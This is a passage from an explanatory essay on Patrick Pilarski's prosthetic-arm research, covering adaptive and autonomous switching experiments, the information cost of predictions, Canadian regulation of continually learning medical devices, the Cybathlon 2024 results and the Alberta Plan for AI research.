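Even with a perfectly ordered menu, the wearer must send one signal for every change of joint. Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski added autonomous switching, in which the arm sometimes changes joints without waiting for a signal. Its software learns to predict whether the wearer would use the new joint or go back to the old one if the arm switched now. It learns from a value that is 1 when the wearer finishes switching and moves a different joint, and 0 when the wearer returns to the same one. If the prediction passes 0.3 while the arm is still, the arm switches. If the wearer then goes back to the old joint, that undoes the switch and also trains the software to stop making it.

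They tested the unlearning with an experienced able-bodied operator, who used a game controller to swing the arm's shoulder from side to side and open and close the gripper at each end. The arm had to reach each end four times before it began switching by itself, about 70 seconds into the session. Then the operator stopped using the gripper on the right, and after three corrections the arm no longer switched there.

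In a second experiment, another able-bodied person controlled the arm with muscle signals and tried each method in four three-minute sessions. In some sessions, the researchers added a vibration on the forearm that grew stronger as the arm came closer to switching. In a representative trial, the arm switched on its own 12 times with the vibration and once without it. Without the warning, the subject was often unsure whether the arm was about to act, and made more mistakes.

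So the usefulness of the more autonomous arm depended on the feedback pathway. With the vibration, the subject made significantly fewer manual switches than with adaptive switching alone, although he spent about the same time switching on average. He also said he came to need the vibration less, because he could tell when the arm would switch for him. If communicative capital exists, it should look like this on the human side, although this is one man's report about a very simple task.

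An arm that switches before the wearer asks can also cause worse mistakes than a badly ordered menu. A wearer who means to lower the elbow might open the hand instead and drop a cup of coffee. The experimental arm played a sound at every switch, which helps only if the wearer reacts in time. Edwards concluded that autonomous switching still needed more accurate predictions.

### Newer tests

Later studies have mostly applied the idea in new settings. Mathewson and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment, led by Adam Parker, on predictions as feedback. A blindfolded person in noise-cancelling headphones steered a wearable extra limb around a confined space, trying to come close to the walls without touching them. There were three conditions, in which the limb gave no feedback, signalled contact, or signalled when it predicted contact. The predictive signal significantly reduced the current the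 motors drew in collisions. The University of Alberta's *Can you really collaborate with a robot?* (2024) describes the central experiment of Parker's doctoral thesis, in which two groups of able-bodied participants used a simulated prosthesis to move a flexible plastic cup without crushing it.

The BLINC Lab also lists a 2022 study that combined adaptive switching with exoskeleton control. *Joint Action is a Framework for Understanding Partnerships* (2024) compares how closely adaptive switching, fixed-order switching and pattern recognition resemble the way two people coordinate. It recommends more prediction learning and smoother coordination, but it surveys controllers and reports no new trial with users.

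None of these is the larger study that Edwards and colleagues described in 2016 as their next step, which would involve several amputee and able-bodied subjects and a more complex task. Pattern recognition is further along. Mathewson and colleagues cite randomised clinical trials in which it beat conventional control on standard tasks. In *Re-thinking How Humans Collaborate with Intelligent Machines*, Pilarski still lists measuring how much prediction learning contributes to communicative capital among the lab's aims.

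### Almost free

Pilarski told Unite.AI that well-matched partners can almost transmit information "for free". Some arithmetic shows how far this can be true. Suppose an arm has eight functions. If all eight are equally likely, the wearer has to supply log₂ 8 = 3 bits to pick one, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers. Now suppose the arm has learned that, in this situation, the wearer wants one particular function with probability 0.9, and that the other seven share the remaining 0.1 equally. Each of those has a probability of 1 in 70, and the average falls to a quarter of what it was:

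0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 70 ≈ 0.14 + 0.61 = 0.75 bits

The usual choice requires only 0.15 bits from the wearer, so "almost" free is a fair description of it. But each unusual choice now requires about 6.1 bits, twice as many as without any prediction.

If the wearer's habits change, the saving can turn into a loss. Someone who starts using all eight functions equally often, with an arm still set up for the old favourite, would need about 5.4 bits on average instead of 3. The change does less harm with a real menu than with this ideal code because the menu has only eight places. With the favourite first and the rest in random order, the wearer gives 1.4 signals on average. When all eight functions become equally likely, that rises to 4.5, the same as for a menu in random order. An arm that keeps learning can then recover the saving. The experimental arm adjusted after three corrections,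 although it only had to relearn one simple movement.

The arm's sensors and its earlier learning supply the bits that the wearer no longer sends. Mathewson and colleagues therefore treat communicative capital as an investment, which takes time and effort before it brings any benefit. As with Ashby's water bath, the benefit depends on repetition. Someone who makes coffee in the same kitchen every morning would soon gain more than they put in, while someone whose work changes from day to day would spend more time correcting the arm and benefit less.

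## Interviews of 2024 and 2025: continual learning, the Alberta Plan and trust

By 2024 Pilarski was asking what it would take for a person and a prosthetic limb to keep improving together outside the laboratory. In *AI and Prosthetics* (2024), an Amii interview with Alona Fyshe, he called a robot worn on the body a natural setting for studying "human-machine alignment".

Pilarski used the word alignment to mean a fit between one wearer and one device, rather than its usual meaning in AI research, which is getting an AI system to pursue what people intend or value. He compared the AI to a translator that learns how a particular person expresses themselves, "not an average on someone else's life".

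This is a much easier problem than aligning a general AI system. An arm has one wearer, so nobody has to decide whose values count, and the wearer sees almost at once whether the hand did what they wanted. A general system may serve millions of people who disagree, and some of its results are hard for any of them to check. Pilarski counts it as progress when the wearer and the arm both change to suit each other, but most alignment researchers would worry about a general system that changed what people want until they were satisfied with it.

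Fyshe asked how an arm can detect that it has done the wrong thing. The wearer can reward or correct it, or the arm can learn the patterns of the wearer's life without asking for feedback. Pilarski said the second approach had been really successful. Fyshe compared it to her phone, which offers her YouTube in the evening. Learning from habits is less work for the wearer, but habits don't always reflect preferences. For example, someone who avoids using the wrist because it takes too many signals to reach may teach the arm to put the wrist even further down the menu.

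Pilarski said the lab would focus for the next five years on prostheses that surgeons anchor directly to the bone. Surgeons would also rewire nerves so that more signals could pass in both directions. That could weaken one argument for predictive arms, since a wearer with more signals has less need for an arm that predicts. Pilarski still expected to need new learning methods to interpret the extra signals and send useful ones back.

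### Intelligence on the arm

Much of today's AI runs in distant data centres. Pilarski told Amii that a prosthetic arm shouldn't depend on one. Its owner might drive under a bridge, lose phone service and find that the arm no longer does what they want "because it's actually its brain's living in a cloud", which he said would be disastrous.

Delay is a problem even with good reception. The adaptive switching software of 2016 read the arm's sensors 20 times a second, which left 50 milliseconds for each cycle, and a round trip to a data centre can use up much of that. The arm that the lab took to a competition in October 2024 had an onboard computer, according to *DoM's Dr. Patrick Pilarski and team places 8th in the world* (McMaster, 2025).

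Pilarski described his goal as the opposite of the trend towards very large systems in global infrastructure. But he wanted to take what those systems offer and "distil it down" until it could run on the device and keep developing there. So an arm could start with a compressed pre-trained model and then learn from its wearer.

He wanted this intelligence to be "owned and trusted by the users". He did not define ownership, and putting the computer in the arm gives users only part of it. The arm would keep working if the manufacturer shut down its servers, and a record of the owner's day would not have to leave the house. But a manufacturer can still lock the software on an arm that somebody has paid for. Urban Affairs reported that the BLINC Lab releases its code as open source, which at least lets other people inspect and change it.

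An arm that learns is harder to trust, because the wearer has to know what it will do and learning changes that. Edify (2025) raised the related question of how to preserve a person's autonomy when their limb uses AI, and noted that philosophy students work beside the engineers in the lab.

### Certifying an arm that keeps changing

Pilarski's remaining condition was that regulators could certify the device. Continual learning makes this difficult because a regulator examines an arm as it is on the day of the application, but a learning arm soon behaves differently. After a year, no two wearers' arms may behave alike, so a good average result in a trial is weaker evidence of how any particular arm will behave.

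Health Canada, the country's health regulator, has a partial answer called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance how the software may change. If Health Canada authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying to amend its licence each time. The idea appeared in the regulator's *Draft guidance document* (2023) and in the final version, *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in October 2024 that Health Canada was accepting such plans.

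Parts of the draft come close to describing Pilarski's arm. It lists reinforcement learning among the methods a manufacturer might use. It allows for changes that differ between devices according to a patient's characteristics, and its examples of who might make a change include the patient and the software itself. It treats both the training algorithm and the model it produces as part of the regulated system, so a regulator could examine how an arm learns as well as what it has learned so far.

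The plan must set limits on performance and explain how the manufacturer will test, monitor and, if necessary, undo changes. Health Canada's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, which it wrote with the American and British regulators, adds that changes must stay within the device's original purpose. It also recommends ways to stop or reverse a change that fails to meet its performance criteria.

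Adaptive switching could fit these rules quite well. A manufacturer could promise that learning would only reorder the menu, that every function would stay reachable, and that the arm would return to a fixed order if the wearer began to need more signals than before. Autonomous switching would be harder to approve, because the arm acts before the wearer asks.

The speed of learning is a further obstacle. A company that retrains its software every few months can test each change before release, but an arm that updates itself many times a second can't. The manufacturer would have to persuade the regulator to accept the learning method itself, along with firm limits on what it can change. The outcome is uncertain because the draft gives information to consider but doesn't prescribe the evidence needed in every case.

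The final guidance kept the plans and tied them to licence conditions such as further testing, according to the law firm BLG's summary, *Health Canada’s evolving regulatory framework for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025). The plans have since become more valuable to manufacturers. NSF's *New Health Canada Guidance Documents for Medical Devices Published (March/April 2026)* (2026) reports that the department now treats more software changes as significant but exempts changes within an approved plan. Since January 2026 the health minister has also been able to add conditions to a licence at any point in a device's life. The requirement to seek approval for significant changes applies mainly to the two highest of Canada's four risk classes, so its effect on an adaptive arm would depend on the arm's class.

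### Designing with the people who wear the arms

Amii's *Are Prosthetics About to Get a WHOLE LOT Smarter?* (January 2025), a podcast episode hosted by Fyshe and Scott Lilwall, was about how the lab works with prosthesis wearers. Amii calls the approach participatory design and describes the lab's "test pilots" as more like members of the research team than study subjects. Pilarski argued that researchers otherwise miss things that only a wearer knows.

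The lab had just tried this in public. In October 2024 it competed for the first time in the Cybathlon, where contestants race through everyday tasks. It sent a team of eight, with Chris Neilson as pilot of its Bento Arm. Urban Affairs reported that the 3D-printed arm weighed 600 grams, while the one Neilson usually wears weighs 2.5 kilograms.

The arm race had ten tasks. *Participation to the Cybathlon Global Edition 2024*, a rival team's page, describes some of the heavier ones: carrying a crate of weighted bottles, moving a casserole dish and a frying pan from a stove, and storing dishes in tight spaces. Back in Edmonton, Neilson showed reporters finer work, guiding a wand through a bending maze and putting a marble, a credit card, a Lego block and a key in their places on a block.

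CTV News' *U of A lab showcases innovations in prosthetic technologies* reported that the arm recognises "brain signals", though the signals it described came from the muscles. Neilson told CTV that the nerves that once ran to his forearm had re-embedded themselves after the amputation, so when he imagines closing his hand, his muscles twitch slightly, especially around the scar. In the University of Alberta's *Smart prosthetic connects the digital and the physical* (2025), Pilarski compared Neilson's task to driving a race car.

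Neilson finished eighth. HandsOn, a team from Southeast University in Nanjing, won with a light prosthesis that combined motors with body-powered parts, according to Amplitude's *Cybathlon 2024*. Bionicohand, a French open-source arm, came second. It had the best score in the preliminary round but failed the hot-wire task in the final.

Pilarski already knew that advanced robotics doesn't guarantee a win, having noted in his 2017 interview with Embedded.fm that a non-robotic arm won the 2016 race. Both results fit what wearers had told him about the speed and reliability of cable-driven arms. The results are weaker evidence against continual learning, because pilots can rehearse a known list of tasks for months. An arm that adapts during use should help most when its owner's needs change, which the race hardly tests.

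The contest did test whether engineers had listened to the wearer. Pilarski told Urban Affairs that the trap is to think "let's create cool technology", and that the Cybathlon forces researchers and users to work together. The arm's low weight is a good example of what this collaboration can achieve, since Pilarski had often heard complaints about weight. But the lab changed the weight and the control method together, so it's impossible to tell from Neilson's result how much each one helped him.

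### The Alberta Plan

On March 7, 2025, Pilarski discussed the Alberta Plan with Craig S. Smith, a former New York Times journalist, on the podcast Eye on A.I. (2025). Most of the conversation is about the plan, and about six minutes are about prosthetics, according to the episode's chapter list. In the show's description, the host presents reinforcement learning as a better path than pre-trained models to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The Alberta Plan, which Pilarski signed, is more cautious and describes itself as provisional.

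*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a programme for the next five to ten years to build long-lived agents that operate in a world far more complex than themselves. An agent's only experience is the observation and reward it receives at each moment and the action it takes in response. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

The first of the plan's four distinguishing principles is that agents should learn from ordinary experience, without special training sets, human assistance or access to the inner workings of the world. Sutton and colleagues accept that using human knowledge can improve an AI system, but argue that "such methods typically do not scale with computational resources". People can label only a limited number of examples, while an agent that learns from its own experience can make use of more computing power as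 it becomes available.

The second is temporal uniformity, which means that the agent's learning software works the same way at every moment. The agent has no separate training period before it is put to use. If it learns at all, it learns at every step, which is the strictest form of continual learning.

The third principle is to account for limited computing power. More thinking can produce a better action, but the world keeps changing in the meantime, so it is sometimes better to act fast than to act well. The fourth is that the agent's surroundings may include other intelligent agents, with which it can communicate, cooperate or compete. Prosthesis use is an example of two agents cooperating.

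Twelve steps follow from these principles. The first takes the simplest problem in which continual learning matters. A learner receives a list of input signals, x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to get an output y. It then sees the correct answer, y*, and adjusts every weight:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + αᵢ × (y* − y) × xᵢ

Here αᵢ is the step size for that signal. The correct weights drift over time, so the learner can never stop adjusting.

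In an invented example with one signal, a muscle signal of 1 has meant a grip force of 10, so the model has learned a weight of 10. When the wearer starts to sweat, the same signal means a force of only 6. A frozen model is wrong by 4 from then on. A learner with a step size of 0.1 removes a tenth of its remaining error with every example, so it is wrong by about 1.4 after 10 examples and about 0.5 after 20. A larger step size would correct the error faster but would also react more to random noise. The Alberta Plan's first step is to find methods that automatically set a separate step size for each signal, a problem Günther's group had studied on a robotic arm in 2020.

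The later steps add predictions, actions, planning and the ability to invent subtasks. The result should be a complete agent that keeps replacing the parts of its knowledge it doesn't use.

The arm that Neilson took to Switzerland was not this kind of agent, because he showed the software the patterns he wanted. That amounts to a special training period with human assistance. It is a sensible way to prepare for a race, and it shows how far a useful product can depart from the plan's first two principles.

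Sutton and colleagues also write that every powerful technology could be abused, but more far-sighted intelligence "will overall be good for the world". They say they are convinced of this but give no argument for it. Pilarski likewise gave no argument in 2017 for his hope that a superintelligence would be kind.

Sutton has made bolder predictions on his own. In Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), he put the chance of an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four, and compared its arrival to the rise of life on Earth. The plan he wrote with Pilarski describes five to ten years of research and gives no date for such an AI.

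### An extra cerebellum

The plan's twelfth and last step is intelligence amplification, in which one agent increases another's speed and decision-making capacity. Sutton and colleagues expect two versions. The first, an "exo-cerebellum", is an external counterpart to the part of the brain that helps time and adjust movements, and would mainly make predictions. The second, an "exo-cortex", would also plan and pursue policies on its partner's behalf.

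Pilarski discussed the first version at a symposium in Edmonton in June 2024. In his slides, *Creating an Exocerebellum* (Pilarski, 2024), he wrote that "we are making progress on Step 12" thanks to work on rehabilitation technology. He called a general value function a "digital Purkinje cell", after a type of neuron in the cerebellum, because it learns from experience to predict a signal. One robotic arm had learned, in real time, tens of thousands of such predictions about its position, speed, loads and temperature.

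Pilarski argued that the forecasts can help a person, citing adaptive switching and the vibrations that warned a wearer before an arm acted. He also showed the latest Wrystlebot, a small gripper worn on the wrist, which he called a "weird wrist-mounted robot lobster". It senses muscle activity and movement, takes instructions through buttons, and gives feedback through light and vibration.

Step 12 as written calls for an agent from Step 10, which can set itself subtasks and plan with what it learns. The systems on the slides mostly make predictions, which belong to the plan's early steps. Pilarski acknowledged that people still have to choose what each "cell" predicts and design how its predictions reach the wearer. The plan still allows for this kind of work, because it suggests developing intelligence amplification in parallel with the other steps.

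### Fixed problems and changing ones

Since Pilarski's interviews, the kind of AI that the plan opposed has had extraordinary success. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that the proof was found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Models like Claude first learn from a huge amount of human writing and are then trained further with reinforcement learning.

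This counts against the plan's first principle, or at least its main argument. Sutton and colleagues gave low priority to prepared training data and human assistance because they expected such methods to stop benefiting from more computing power. Yet a model that began with human text and worked with a mathematician proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Reinforcement learning contributed to the proof, so the result supports the plan's emphasis on reward but weakens its case for doing without stored data.

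The proof affects the case for temporal uniformity less. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't change while somebody works on it, and a computer can check each step of a proof. A model can solve such a problem without learning anything that it retains afterward. It may keep notes and read them later, but Sutton and colleagues want the agent's own predictions and policies to change at every step. The proof is not evidence that a model in public use does this, or that it needs to.

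Whether a model needs to keep learning after its release depends on how fast the world changes compared with how often the developer retrains it. For many chatbot questions, a new version every few months may be enough. The signals that control a prosthetic arm can change within minutes, as its owner sweats or gets tired, and no central retraining schedule could keep up.

A pre-trained model might work as well even here. If it had learned from thousands of wearers how sweat distorts muscle signals, it could use the last few minutes of readings to correct the distortion without changing its weights. It would have more trouble with a habit that nobody in the training data shared, particularly one that takes months to develop. A fair test would give the same wearers both kinds of arm to use at home for several months and compare how many corrections they had to make.
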